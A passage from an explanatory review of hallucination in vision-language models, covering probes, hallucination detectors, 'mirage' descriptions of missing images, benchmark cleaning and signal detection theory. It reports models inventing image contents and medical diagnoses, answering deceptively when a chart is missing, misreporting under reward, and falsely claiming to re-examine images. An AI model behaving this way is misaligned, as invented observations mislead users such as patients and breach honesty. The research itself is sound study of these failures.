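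All five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly, but they counted the legs of the altered animals correctly only 2.12% of the time. Across all image types, average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of the answers were the ones Vo and colleagues had predicted from the familiar version. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%.

Two variations support the view that recognizing the subject triggers the familiar answer. Removing the background raised average accuracy to 38.14%, presumably because the subject became harder to recognize. Printing the subject's name on the image, such as "Adidas" on a four-striped logo, lowered accuracy by two to six points.

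The language prior can't explain every error, because a model can evidently also form a misleading expectation from the image itself. Vo and colleagues invented grids, which the models could not have read about, where the number of marks per cell followed a regular pattern except in one cell. The models counted the marks in that cell correctly only 22.44% of the time, and over half of their wrong answers continued the pattern of the surrounding cells.

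Vo and colleagues report that linear probes on vision encoders reached 95.26% accuracy on leg counting, and conclude that the encoders captured the extra leg. This evidence is weaker than the high accuracy makes it seem. The five tested models are closed, so the probed encoders must have come from other models. And if a probe learns to separate edited pictures from unedited ones, it may be detecting traces of the editing instead of legs.

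GPT-5 and Grok-4, which came out later in 2025, made similar errors. Scores were better but still poor in the 2026 tests by Alzahrani and colleagues and by Luo and colleagues, but those tests used different pictures, so the scores don't measure a trend. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) reports the same failure with altered optical illusions, where many models kept their answer after an edit reversed the correct one. It lists low resolution, tangled visual vectors and the language prior among the possible causes, and the models' answers alone aren't enough to distinguish between them.

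### How many errors had the evidence behind them

Veikherman and colleagues tried to measure this in October 2026. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, two open models, for the colour, material or shape of an object in 6,074 everyday photographs. For every wrong answer, they checked whether the model's vectors contained the right one.

The probe translates the vectors into words. At each layer of the language model, it takes the visual tokens that cover the object and applies the step that normally turns a final vector into next-word probabilities. If the object is a yellow car, the probe measures how far "yellow" ranks above "red", "blue" and the other colours. A classifier combines these rankings across layers, and a second probe checks for evidence of the object itself. The visual tokens come before the question, so the colour evidence can't have come from the question's wording.

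The combined probe separated true attributes from false ones well, with an AUROC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen. AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen true attribute scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probe detected evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

Because the probe itself makes mistakes, Veikherman and colleagues also derived a lower bound. They added noise to the object in each photograph and ran the probe again. They assume that when the evidence is truly missing from the vectors, the probe comes up empty at least as often as it does on the noisy photographs. If it comes up empty on a share $a$ of the original errors and a share $n$ of the noisy versions, then at most $a/n$ of the errors can lack the evidence, and

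$$\text{share of errors with unused evidence} \ge 1 - \frac{a}{n}.$$

For LLaVA, $a$ is 15.6%, and the published bound of 77.5% implies that $n$ is about 69%. The bound for Qwen is 61.0%.

The assumption could fail. A vector that encodes only "banana" may rank "yellow" highly even if the model registered nothing about this banana's colour. Noise over the whole object would also hide that it is a banana, so the probe would fail to detect the colour more often on noisy photographs than on clear ones that lack the colour evidence. The true share of unused evidence could then be below the bound.

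An intervention by Veikherman and colleagues gives some independent support. Increasing the language model's attention to the part of the image with the object corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference is in the predicted direction, but about three quarters of the supposedly correctable errors remained. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, found that the deeper layers often attended to the right part of the image even when the answer was wrong. Highlighting this part similarly raised accuracy in four families of models.

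Together, the experiments give good reason to think that many errors on simple questions about visible objects occur because the model fails to use evidence it registered, at least in small open models. Outside researchers can't run such probes on the leading closed models. The results also don't carry over to detecting a faint fracture on a chest X-ray, where the encoder may well be the source of the error.

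### Detecting fabrications from internal signals

If fabrications leave traces inside the model, a program could use those traces to flag them without a record of what the image actually contains. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) shows that the popular idea that a model pays less attention to the image when it invents an object rests largely on a statistical illusion.

Attention to the image falls as a caption gets longer, and fabricated objects tend to appear late. Suppose fabricated objects receive more attention than real ones both early in the caption (11 units versus 10) and late (5 versus 4). If 80% of real objects come early and 80% of fabricated ones come late, real objects still average more attention overall, 8.8 units versus 6.2. These numbers are made up, but Zohrabi and colleagues found the same reversal in captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B. This is an example of Simpson's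 paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are pooled. Repetition has a similar effect, because first mentions of an object draw more attention and fabricated objects are usually mentioned only once.

HaloProbe therefore separates the two kinds of information. One small network estimates the probability $g$ that an object is real from its position and repetition alone. A second network also receives the internal signals, which are mainly the amount and spread of attention in each of the model's 1,024 attention heads, along with the model's confidence in the word. Its training data contain real and fabricated objects in equal proportion at each position and repetition count, so it can't succeed by learning that late objects are suspect. If its estimate is $f$, the combined probability that the object is real is

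$$p = \frac{fg}{fg + (1-f)(1-g)}.$$

An object with doubtful internal signals ($f = 0.4$) gets a probability of 0.86 in a position where 90% of objects are real ($g = 0.9$), and 0.4 in a position where half are real.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, HaloProbe correctly classified 90.0% of objects as real or hallucinated, with an AUROC of 93.5%. Calling every object real would already be about 84% accurate. Replacing the internal signals with noise lowered the AUROC to 81.7%, while replacing position and repetition instead lowered it only to 92.1%.

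Six months later, *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined seven other detectors that need no training. Its baseline scored each object only by how late it first appeared in the caption. Across six models, this baseline averaged an AUROC of 79.7%, while the best detector averaged 81.3%. For both LLaVA models, position divided by the caption's length beat all seven detectors.

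A detector could match the baseline without relying on position, so Chen and colleagues removed the sentences before an object and recomputed its score. This also removed the sentences' content, so they separately tried replacing the sentences with uninformative text, which kept the object in roughly the same place. For two attention-based detectors, position accounted for about 93% and 98% of the change in score on LLaVA-1.5-13B. Those two also performed almost as well when Chen and colleagues kept the caption but replaced the image with a blank one, so little of their performance can come from checking the caption against the image.

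The shortcut fails when the model describes things in a different order. When Chen and colleagues asked it to describe the smallest and least obvious things first, as a blind user might want, fabrications came earlier and the two attention-based detectors did little better than chance. Detectors that compare a word with the image's vectors relied less on position. Combining all seven detectors with position gave an AUROC of 89%, compared with 83% for position alone.

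HaloProbe was not among the seven, but its developers ran two tests that bear on the same problem. When they rebalanced the test objects by position, the second network still reached an AUROC of 87.7%, so its signals contain information beyond position. In the harder test, all the fabricated objects came early and all the real ones late, the reverse of the usual order. HaloProbe's accuracy fell to 62.3%, compared with 52.7% for an ordinary classifier and 50% for guessing. Separating out position made the detector more robust, but still not reliable under that reversal. A blank-image test would show how much of the remaining signal depends on the picture.

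Even a perfect detector of this kind would not show that the model had registered the truth. The model can produce a word with low confidence or an unusual pattern of attention even when its vectors contain no better answer.

### Is it dishonest to encode one thing and state another?

Suppose a probe does find five legs in the vectors of a model that answers "four". Someone might call that answer dishonest, on the following argument:

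1. The model's internal states encode that the animal has five legs.
2. If a model's internal states encode something, the model believes it.
3. The model states, in order to convince someone, that the animal has four legs.
4. Stating the opposite of what one believes in order to convince someone is dishonest.

The first premise is only as reliable as the probe. The fourth follows the definition of lying that Ren and colleagues use for text models. The third requires the statement to serve that purpose, and a wrong count alone doesn't show that it does. Most of the dispute is about the second premise.

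The objection is that unused information isn't belief. Beliefs guide what a person says and does, while the encoded leg count apparently guided nothing. Some of the radiologists in Kundel's studies looked briefly at a nodule and failed to pick it out from its surroundings. Their visual systems may well have carried some trace of it, yet nobody would call their reports lies. The second premise also needs some requirement that the information be used. The pixels encode the number of legs too, and if that were enough for belief, every misreading of a clear photograph would be a lie.

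Shifting a model's vectors or redirecting its attention can bring out the right answer, but this doesn't show that the model could use the information when it first answered, because the intervention changes what the model can use. Similarly, a radiologist may see a missed nodule as soon as a colleague points to it, and that doesn't make the first report dishonest.

A better reply relies on the unaltered model. The LessWrong post *reading into vlm hallucinations using the jacobian lens* describes tests of LLaVA-1.5-7B in which real objects had much stronger internal signals than fabricated ones. When given a choice, such as "is this a lamp or a dog?", the model chose correctly 77 times out of 78. It used the information to answer, so the information meets the requirement of use. But the question supplied the right word, and the model may not have been able to produce it unprompted, just as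 a person may recognize a name on a list without being able to recall it.

Ren and colleagues' method treats a model's consistent answers to neutral questions as its belief, which offers a way to decide such cases. By that standard, the models that saw five-legged animals were mistaken rather than lying. They answered "four" to the neutral question "How many legs does this animal have?" and usually answered yes when asked directly whether a picture showed the familiar version. The model in Hasani Balyani's experiment comes much closer to dishonesty, because it answered the neutral question correctly but often misreported the circle's position when the prompt rewarded doing so.

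If a model's vectors encode five objects but it answers "four", the answer is unfaithful to what the model registered and misleads the user as much as a lie would, even if the model only failed to use its evidence. That failure calls for a better connection between image and answer, whereas a model that misreports because of a reward needs different incentives.

The charge of dishonesty is harder to dismiss when a model describes how it reached its answer. "I counted each leg" is false if the model did no counting, regardless of what it believed about the legs. *A Heart Means Recursion* (2026) cites studies in which models claimed to re-examine an image without doing so, and left influential image cues out of their explanations even more often than text cues. Whether such a claim is a lie depends on whether the model has usable information about its own processing, and the same objection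 about use applies to that information.

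## Descriptions of images that were never supplied

If a model writes "Based on the image provided" when nobody has provided an image, the claim is plainly false, whereas outsiders can rarely check a claim like "I counted each leg". In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) measured how often leading models make this kind of false claim. They use "mirage" to mean a description of an image the model never received, given without expressing doubt or mentioning that the image is missing.

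A mirage is different from a wrong detail about a real image. Suppose a user tries to send a photograph of a table set with a plate, a knife and a glass, but no fork. If the model receives the photograph and reports a fork, it has fabricated a detail. If the upload fails and the model reports a plate, a knife and a glass, the whole description is a mirage, even though it matches the photograph. Checking the description against the photograph would not expose the failure, because the only false part is the implication that the model saw an image.

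A model that openly guesses what a missing image shows may rely on the same language prior as one that describes the image as if it had seen it, but the user knows that the first is guessing. A model that replies "I can't see an image, but place settings usually include a fork" also gives the user a chance to send the photograph again.

### Questions without pictures

To measure how often models produce mirages, Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions about images that do not exist. It has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, tissue slides, licence plates, paintings and satellite views. The researchers sent each question without an image or further instructions, except that they added "Answer based on the image." to questions that also make sense without a picture, such as what phase the moon is in. GPT-5 then judged whether each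 answer mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. Answers that did neither counted as mirages.

The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they produced mirages more than 60% of the time, and newer versions of a model sometimes did so more often than older ones. The models invented specific details. Gemini 3 Pro gave BYR 3342 as the number on a Texas licence plate and counted ninety-eight people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 reported kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle, each with matching microscopic details.

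The scoring rule is crude. It may miss an answer that describes a nonexistent slide but adds "probably", and it may count a general answer that never refers to a picture. The examples show that mirages happen, but the exact rate depends on the rule. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports rates between 57.3% and 75.0% for 14 models on a much larger set of 19,004 samples. It uses a broader definition, which covers any confident answer given without relevant visual evidence.

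Instructions meant to keep a model close to the image made mirages more frequent. Asadi and colleagues repeated the test with a prompt that included the sentence "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." Most models then produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The sentence presupposes that there is visual evidence, and the models apparently responded as if there were.

A line such as "Number of attachments: 1" had a similar effect. The models' consumer apps had acknowledged missing images more often than the developer interfaces did, but adding this line removed most of the difference. A similar line could easily appear in practice when a photograph fails to upload but the software still records an attachment.

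### Invented scans and disease

Asadi and colleagues also studied what a model reports when it invents a medical image. They asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe an image and give a final diagnosis, 200 times for each of five types: a skin mole, an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity), a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. They told the model in the prompt that there was one attachment, but they attached nothing.

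"Normal" and no diagnosis at all were each among the most common single results, but diseases were far more common in total. They included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that requires treatment within hours. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could therefore receive a frightening diagnosis.

Asadi and colleagues see these results as a bias towards alarming interpretations. The invented diagnoses are mostly diseases, but the experiment doesn't show that disease is overrepresented compared with the images people really send. People who ask for a diagnosis often have a reason to, and pathologists mostly examine tissue that somebody already suspects is diseased. The result also comes from one model and a prompt that asked for a diagnosis. GPT-5 invented a normal chest X-ray when it was asked, in a Phantom-0 question, whether the X-ray showed anything abnormal.

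Even so, this expectation could explain part of what Wang and Li's models invented on normal chest X-rays, if it partly persists when a model does have an image.

### How much accuracy remains without images

A model that invents an image can still choose the right answer in a multiple-choice test. Asadi and colleagues measured this with a "mirage score":

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}} \times 100\%.$$

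Four models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) were given six widely used tests, three medical or biological and three general, with and without the images or video frames. The prompts were the same in both cases. Without the visual input, the models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy. The share kept on individual tests ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical tests towards the top.

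These percentages overstate how much the text reveals, because they include lucky guesses. One of the tests, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that scored 80% with the images and 50% without them would have a mirage score of 62.5%, although a coin toss would also score 50%.

Asadi and colleagues also report that accuracy without images was always greater than the gain from adding them. Their counts of correct answers do not quite support this for Gemini 3 Pro. On MicroVQA, a test about microscope images, it answered 335 of 1,042 questions correctly without the images (32.1%) and 68.8% with them, a gain of 36.7 points. On MedXpertQA-MM, a test of expert medical knowledge, it scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points from them. The counts may come from a different run. Without images, Gemini 3 Pro still scored well above the 20% expected from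 guessing among five options, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 43% and 50% on both tests.

Asadi and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, to answer questions about chest X-rays without the images. It is a language model with 3 billion parameters and cannot process images. They trained it on 100,000 public questions and answers from ReXVQA, a set of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays from four US health systems, and tested it on questions the organizers had kept private. The model scored higher than all the leading vision-language models in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that described the X-rays, and some of these explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones.

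The result is little evidence about the skill of radiologists. The small model was trained on 100,000 questions of the same kind, so it could learn which answers tend to follow which wording, and the radiologists had no such advantage. Its developers had released it about nine months before ReXVQA appeared, so it is unlikely to have memorized the test. The experiment does show that a model can score high on ReXVQA without any ability to read an X-ray, and that a convincing explanation is no evidence of that ability either.

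### Answering and guessing

To find questions that can be answered without the image, test designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this method with leaving the image out and saying nothing. They gave GPT-5.1 the questions from three tests both ways. In the guessing condition, the prompt also asked the model to give a reason for its best guess.

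GPT-5.1 did worse on all three tests when the prompt asked it to guess. Of the 30 subjects in the general test MMMU-Pro, it was more accurate in 23 when the prompt didn't mention the missing image, less accurate in 5 and equally accurate in 2. Whatever the reason for the difference, test builders who rely on the usual check will miss some questions that a model can answer from the text.

Asadi and colleagues think this happens because the model works in two modes. When it treats the task as guesswork, it relies cautiously on the obvious clues in the question. When it proceeds as if there were an image, it also uses hidden patterns in the test.

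There are simpler explanations. Naming the test in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, which suggests models have learned something about particular tests, perhaps from questions that leaked into their training data. An extra sentence about a missing image makes the prompt less like the original and could interfere with recall. The request for a reason may also have changed the answers. The comparison covers one model and does not measure its internal states, so it cannot show that GPT-5.1 formed anything like a picture. Asadi and colleagues say their account of the mechanism is an inference.

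### Removing the questions that text can answer

Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean for comparing models on questions that require the image:

1. Each model in the comparison answers the whole test without images, and the prompt does not mention that they are missing.
2. The researchers discard every question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. As an option, they train a text-only model on the discarded questions and any public training set, and also discard the questions that this model answers correctly.
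4. All the models answer the remaining questions with the images.

They applied the procedure to three tests, without the optional step. The table gives each model's accuracy with images before and after cleaning.

| Test | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
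| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

About three quarters of the questions disappeared. This doesn't mean that three quarters were answerable from the text, because B-Clean also discards questions that a model got right by luck. If three models guess independently among five options, the probability that at least one of them is right is

$$1 - 0.8^3 \approx 49\%.$$

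B-Clean would therefore discard about half of a five-option test even if the text contained no clues at all.

Cleaning also leaves only questions on which every model's expectation from the text was wrong. A model that still relies on its expectations when it has the image will do badly on these questions, possibly worse than chance, as GPT-5.1 did on MicroVQA. The drop in accuracy therefore reflects both the removal of questions that were too easy and the selection of questions on which these models' expectations mislead them.

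The only change in the models' order was that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on two of the three tests. After cleaning, they were about five questions apart on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM, too few to establish which model is better. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three tests. Asadi and colleagues advise against treating the cleaned scores as absolute measures or comparing them with the scores of a model that was not used in the cleaning, since adding another model would remove more questions.

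### When the text ought to help

It does not follow that a question is bad because a model can often answer it from the text. Radiologists usually know the patient's age and symptoms, and they should use them. If a patient has had a fever and a cough for three days, a faint shadow on the X-ray is more likely to be pneumonia than the same shadow in someone without symptoms. In terms of probability,

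$$\text{odds after the image} = \text{odds from the context} \times \text{strength of the image evidence},$$

where the strength of the evidence is how much more likely the image would be with the disease than without it. A reader who ignored the context would make more mistakes.

Cleaning can penalize the correct use of context. Suppose 80% of patients with a certain history have pneumonia, and a model that isn't shown the images always answers "pneumonia" for them. B-Clean discards those 80% and keeps only the patients with something else. When the X-rays are unclear, a model that weighs the history correctly will do worse on the remaining cases than a model that ignores the history, though the first model would do better in a clinic.

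A test whose only clues would also be available in practice, such as a patient's symptoms, can be a good test of diagnosis even if it is a poor test of vision. Patterns in how a program wrote the answer options would not be available in practice, and they probably explain much of the small text-only model's success on ReXVQA.

A better test of vision keeps the text fixed and changes the image so that the right answer changes, as *MissingBench-Verified* does with edited photographs. Such edits are harder to make for medical images, where an editor would have to convincingly add or remove a tumour, but researchers could instead pair real patients who have similar histories but different findings. For existing tests, reporting scores with and without images side by side would take little work and discard nothing, and Asadi and colleagues also recommend it.

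### Text cues or a false image

A model could produce a mirage by working out a likely answer from the wording alone, or by forming an internal representation of an image it never received and answering from that. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder et al., 2026) suggests that both happen and that they need different remedies. Removing clues from the text would help against the first but not the second.

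The researchers also looked for signs of mirages in models that did have the image, on the theory that a model may ignore an image it has received. For each question, GPT-4o-mini wrote four paraphrases, and a model answered all five versions with and without the image. If the two answers to a version agreed and used similar words, the answer with the image counted as mirage-like. If, without the image, the model said it could not answer, the answer with the image counted as not mirage-like. Small changes in wording sometimes switched a model from one behaviour to the other. The researchers trained linear probes on the resulting pairs of answers, which were about the same image and nearly the same question.

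On VQA-RAD, the probes classified 75% of the answers correctly for Ovis2.5-2B and 72% for Qwen3-VL-32B, where guessing gives 50%. A classifier given only the words of the answers reached 62% and 59%. On MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA, the probes were right between 57% and 68% of the time. Probes that compared the vectors with and without the image reached 97% and 96% on VQA-RAD. These probes had an advantage, because the labels depend on how the model behaved without the image, and the probes had access to vectors from that condition.

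Ben-Levi and colleagues explain the better results on VQA-RAD by the kind of mirage they think it produces. Its questions are short and give little away, so a model that answers without using the real image would have to imagine one. The other two tests would produce a mixture of both kinds, which is harder for a single probe to separate. To measure how much the text gives away, they compare the probability of the correct answer $a^*$ after the question $Q$ with its probability after an empty question, $Q_\emptyset$ ("What is the answer?"):

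$$\text{PHI}(Q) = \log p(a^* \mid Q) - \log p(a^* \mid Q_\emptyset).$$

Ovis's Prior Harnessing Index (PHI) averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro. With natural logarithms, this means the question made the correct answer about 3.3 times as likely. The index averaged 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD, where the question made the correct answer less likely.

This supports the claim that the text of VQA-RAD offers little help, but it doesn't show that the models imagined a picture instead. Nobody decoded a false shadow or fracture from the models' vectors, and the probes found no sign of mirages in the vision encoder or the projector. Many VQA-RAD questions also have only two possible answers, so a model biased towards "yes" can give the same answer with and without the image. The image may also have supported the answer the model would have given without it, in which case the answer counted as mirage-like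 was properly grounded.

Another result counts against a simple division between the two kinds of mirage. Ben-Levi and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to separate the questions in the other two tests into those that people need the image to answer and those they don't, but training the probes on one group at a time did not make them more accurate. The researchers present the two kinds of mirage as a hypothesis and say that testing it would require changing the models' internal states.

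### The laboratories' own tests

OpenAI tested for this failure before it had a name. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it removed the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, and counted how often a model answered deceptively instead of admitting that the chart was missing. The rate was 87% for o3 and 9% for GPT-5's reasoning version, which OpenAI had rewarded during training for admitting that it could not complete such tasks.

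The improvement did not last. Four months later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave separate figures for questions with strict and lenient rules about the form of the answer:

| Test | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Missing chart, strict output format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing chart, lenient output format | 34.1% | 54% |
| Browsing tool returns errors | 9.4% | 9.1% |
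| Ordinary user traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |

OpenAI attributes part of the increase to prompts such as "Only output an integer". GPT-5.2 followed the format, which prevented it from reporting that the chart was missing. But the rate also rose by 20 points under the lenient format, so strict formats explain only part of the increase. The format made almost no difference for GPT-5.1.

It is debatable whether a bare integer counts as deception, since the developer's rule allowed no honest reply. But the developer presumably wrote the rule expecting a chart, and would rather receive an error message than an invented number. Developers can avoid the conflict by allowing an answer such as "no image".

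The table also shows that a model's honesty in one situation is a poor guide to its honesty in another. Between the two models, deception fell sharply in ordinary traffic and hardly changed when a browsing tool failed, but it rose when a chart was missing. This limits what can be inferred from newer results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes a test in which a task requires a search tool that isn't available. At the highest reasoning setting, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely as Astra to leave the problem unmentioned. But a model that admits to a missing search tool may still describe a missing chart. Newer models also aren't always better at noticing gaps. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking asked for missing context in health conversations much less often than GPT-5.2.

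Anthropic uses a broader test. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes 500 prompts that refer to an absent attachment or contain an unfilled placeholder, and another 500 that require tools the model doesn't have. Mythos Preview avoided inventing anything in 93.8% of the prompts with missing context and 84.8% of those with missing tools. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 91.8% and 89.5%. The two-point difference on missing context is about ten prompts, so it isn't good evidence that either model is better. These rates aren't directly comparable with the much worse ones on Phantom-0, because an absent attachment may be a text document and the prompts and scoring rules differ.

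A missing image is in principle the easiest case to prevent, because ordinary software can check whether a message contains one before the model runs. A blank or wrong image passes that check. Miah and colleagues use a separate encoder to measure how well the image matches the question, and withhold the answer if the match is poor. This reduced the rate of mirages to 7.5%. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a training method that lowered the rate on blank and wrong images from 45–88% to 3–18% across ten models, although the models then also declined some questions about valid images. The training eliminated mirages on blank images. The remaining mirages involved wrong images of the right kind, such as another patient's chest X-ray. Such an image may not conflict with the question, so preventing that error depends on the records that link the X-ray to the patient.

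## Separating the ability to see from the readiness to say yes

A model that learns to decline questions about wrong images, but also starts declining some about valid ones, has become more cautious but not necessarily better at telling the two apart. In any yes-or-no task, a reader who reports fewer things that aren't there may have improved, or may just say yes less often and miss more of what is there. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) applies this distinction to hallucination in AI systems, where some models invent things because they lack the relevant knowledge and others because they are too ready to assert.

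Radiology researchers have separated the two since the 1960s with signal detection theory, which grew out of research on radar.

### Evidence and criterion

Suppose a model answers "Is there a fork in the image?" for many photographs, some with a fork and some without. The theory represents the evidence for a fork that the model gets from each photograph as a single number. This number is usually higher when there is a fork, but it may be low for a half-hidden fork and high for a spoon handle. A graph of how often each number occurs would therefore show two overlapping bell curves, one for photographs without a fork and, further to the right, one for photographs with a fork.

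The reader says yes when the evidence exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. The hit rate $H$ is the same as sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate $F$, the share of absent things that get a yes, is one minus specificity. Because the curves overlap, no criterion avoids both misses and false alarms. Lowering the criterion raises both $H$ and $F$.

Nobody can observe the two curves directly, but $H$ and $F$ are enough to reconstruct them if both are normal curves of the same width. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on a standard normal curve, in standard deviations from the centre. For example, $z(0.5) = 0$, $z(0.84) \approx 1$ and $z(0.16) \approx -1$. The distance between the centres of the two curves is the reader's discriminability,

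$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

and the position of the criterion, measured from the point midway between the centres, is

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

A negative $c$ means the reader says yes readily, and a positive $c$ means it says yes only when the evidence is strong. A reader that guesses has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so its $d'$ is zero no matter how often it says yes.

Two readers from the earlier examples have nearly opposite values of $c$. GPT-6.1 Sol, which almost never overlooked an essential part but often reported parts that weren't there, has a $c$ of −1.46. The radiologists who looked for tuberculosis in China made the opposite errors and have a $c$ of +1.45. The two $d'$ values (2.8 and 2.0) can't be compared as measures of skill because the tasks were different. Comparing $d'$ makes more sense when readers judge the same images. The expert and the trainees who read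 chest X-rays for COVID-19 had similar sensitivity, but the expert's $d'$ was about 1.7 and the trainees' 0.9.

### Two models with the same accuracy

Consider two invented models. Model A has 90% hits and 20% false alarms, and model B has 80% and 10%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $d'$ | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| $c$ | −0.22 | +0.22 |
| Accuracy, half of the objects present | 85% | 85% |
| F1, half present | 0.857 | 0.842 |
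| Accuracy, 5% present | 80.5% | 89.5% |
| F1, 5% present | 0.316 | 0.432 |
| Share of yes answers that are right, 5% present | 19% | 30% |

The models separate present from absent equally well and differ only in their criteria. F1, a common score in machine learning, nevertheless ranks A first when half of the objects are present. Its formula is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{2 \times \text{hits} + \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}},$$

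where each term is a count. Correct "no" answers don't appear in it, so a model that says yes more readily can gain from the extra hits without getting less credit for the correct refusals it gives up.

When objects are rare, the order reverses. The photographs in MS-COCO have labels for 80 kinds of object. If a photograph contains four of them and someone asks about all 80, 5% of the questions concern something present. On average, model A would report 3.6 objects that are there and 15.2 that aren't, while model B would report 3.2 and 7.6. So for each additional real object that A finds, it also reports 19 more that aren't there. That may be acceptable to someone checking a floor for broken glass, but it is hardly acceptable to someone who wants to know what is in a photograph.

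The best criterion depends on how rare the object is and on how much each error costs. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad and 5% of the objects are present, a reader makes the fewest errors by saying yes only when the evidence is at least 19 times as likely with the object as without it. For a $d'$ of 2.12, this puts the criterion at

$$c = \frac{\ln 19}{2.12} \approx 1.39,$$

with 37% hits and 0.7% false alarms. Accuracy is then 96.2%, barely above the 95% that a model gets by always answering "no". If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the two considerations cancel and the best criterion is back at zero.

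### From single answers to a curve

Suppose radiologists try a new kind of X-ray and detect more cancers but also raise more false alarms. The new images may be clearer, or the radiologists may have relaxed their criterion for reporting a cancer. Neither sensitivity nor specificity alone can show which happened, because the criterion affects both. Researchers therefore plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible criterion, which gives the ROC curve (receiver operating characteristic, a name from radar). A change of criterion moves the radiologists along the same curve, while better discriminability lifts the whole curve towards the top left corner, where they detect every cancer and raise no false alarms.

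Radiologists don't have to read the same images again with a different criterion to produce such a curve. They can rate their confidence once, and the researcher then treats each rating as a possible cut-off. In this invented example, a radiologist rates 100 X-rays with a nodule and 100 without:

| Rating | With nodule | Without nodule | Hits if this rating or higher means yes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
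| Definitely present | 50 | 2 | 50% | 2% |
| Probably present | 20 | 8 | 70% | 10% |
| Unsure | 15 | 20 | 85% | 30% |
| Probably absent | 10 | 30 | 95% | 60% |
| Definitely absent | 5 | 40 | 100% | 100% |

The area under the straight lines joining these points is 0.87, if ties between an X-ray with a nodule and one without count as half. This area is the AUROC, which researchers also use to score probes. *Receiver operator characteristic analysis primer* explains that, unlike sensitivity, specificity and accuracy, the area doesn't depend on the threshold the reader chooses. If the normal curves have equal width, $d'$ alone determines the area, which is 0.93 for both models A and B.

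A vision-language model normally gives only a yes or a no, which is one point on its curve. If its developer or an outside researcher can see the probabilities of the next token, they can compute the log-odds

$$s = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

for each question and use $s$ as the confidence rating. Choosing the likelier answer amounts to a cut-off at zero. Other cut-offs give the rest of the curve, and no one has to run the model again. Where a closed model hides its token probabilities, researchers can ask it for a rating instead, although its stated confidence may order the images differently.

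The area averages over criteria that would be useless in practice, such as one with 60% false alarms, and it doesn't show which criterion the model applies when a user asks a question. Two models with the same area can differ as much as A and B.

### POPE

The best-known benchmark of object hallucination, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), uses yes-or-no questions. Li, Du and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. They chose 500 MS-COCO photographs with more than three labelled objects and wrote six questions about each, in the form "Is there a chair in the image?" Three are about objects in the photograph and three are about absent objects, so "yes" is right half the time, apart from errors in the labels.

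The test has three versions of 3,000 questions each, which differ in how the absent objects are chosen. In the random version, they are chosen at random from the objects not in the photograph. In the popular version, they are the most frequent objects in the whole collection that the photograph lacks. In the adversarial version, they are the absent objects that most often appear together with the objects in the photograph. For a photograph of a table with a plate, a question in the random version might be about an elephant, and one in the adversarial version about a fork. Li and colleagues had found that models invent common objects most. In the captions of four models, roughly half of the invented objects belonged to the ten most frequent kinds.

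Their main score is F1, but they also report the hit rate $H$ and the share of questions answered yes. With equal numbers of present and absent objects, that share is the average of $H$ and the false-alarm rate $F$, so $F$ can be calculated from the two reported figures, and $d'$ and $c$ from $H$ and $F$. The false-alarm rates and the last two columns below are calculated this way.

| Model (2023) | Absent objects | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 | $d'$ | $c$ |
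|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
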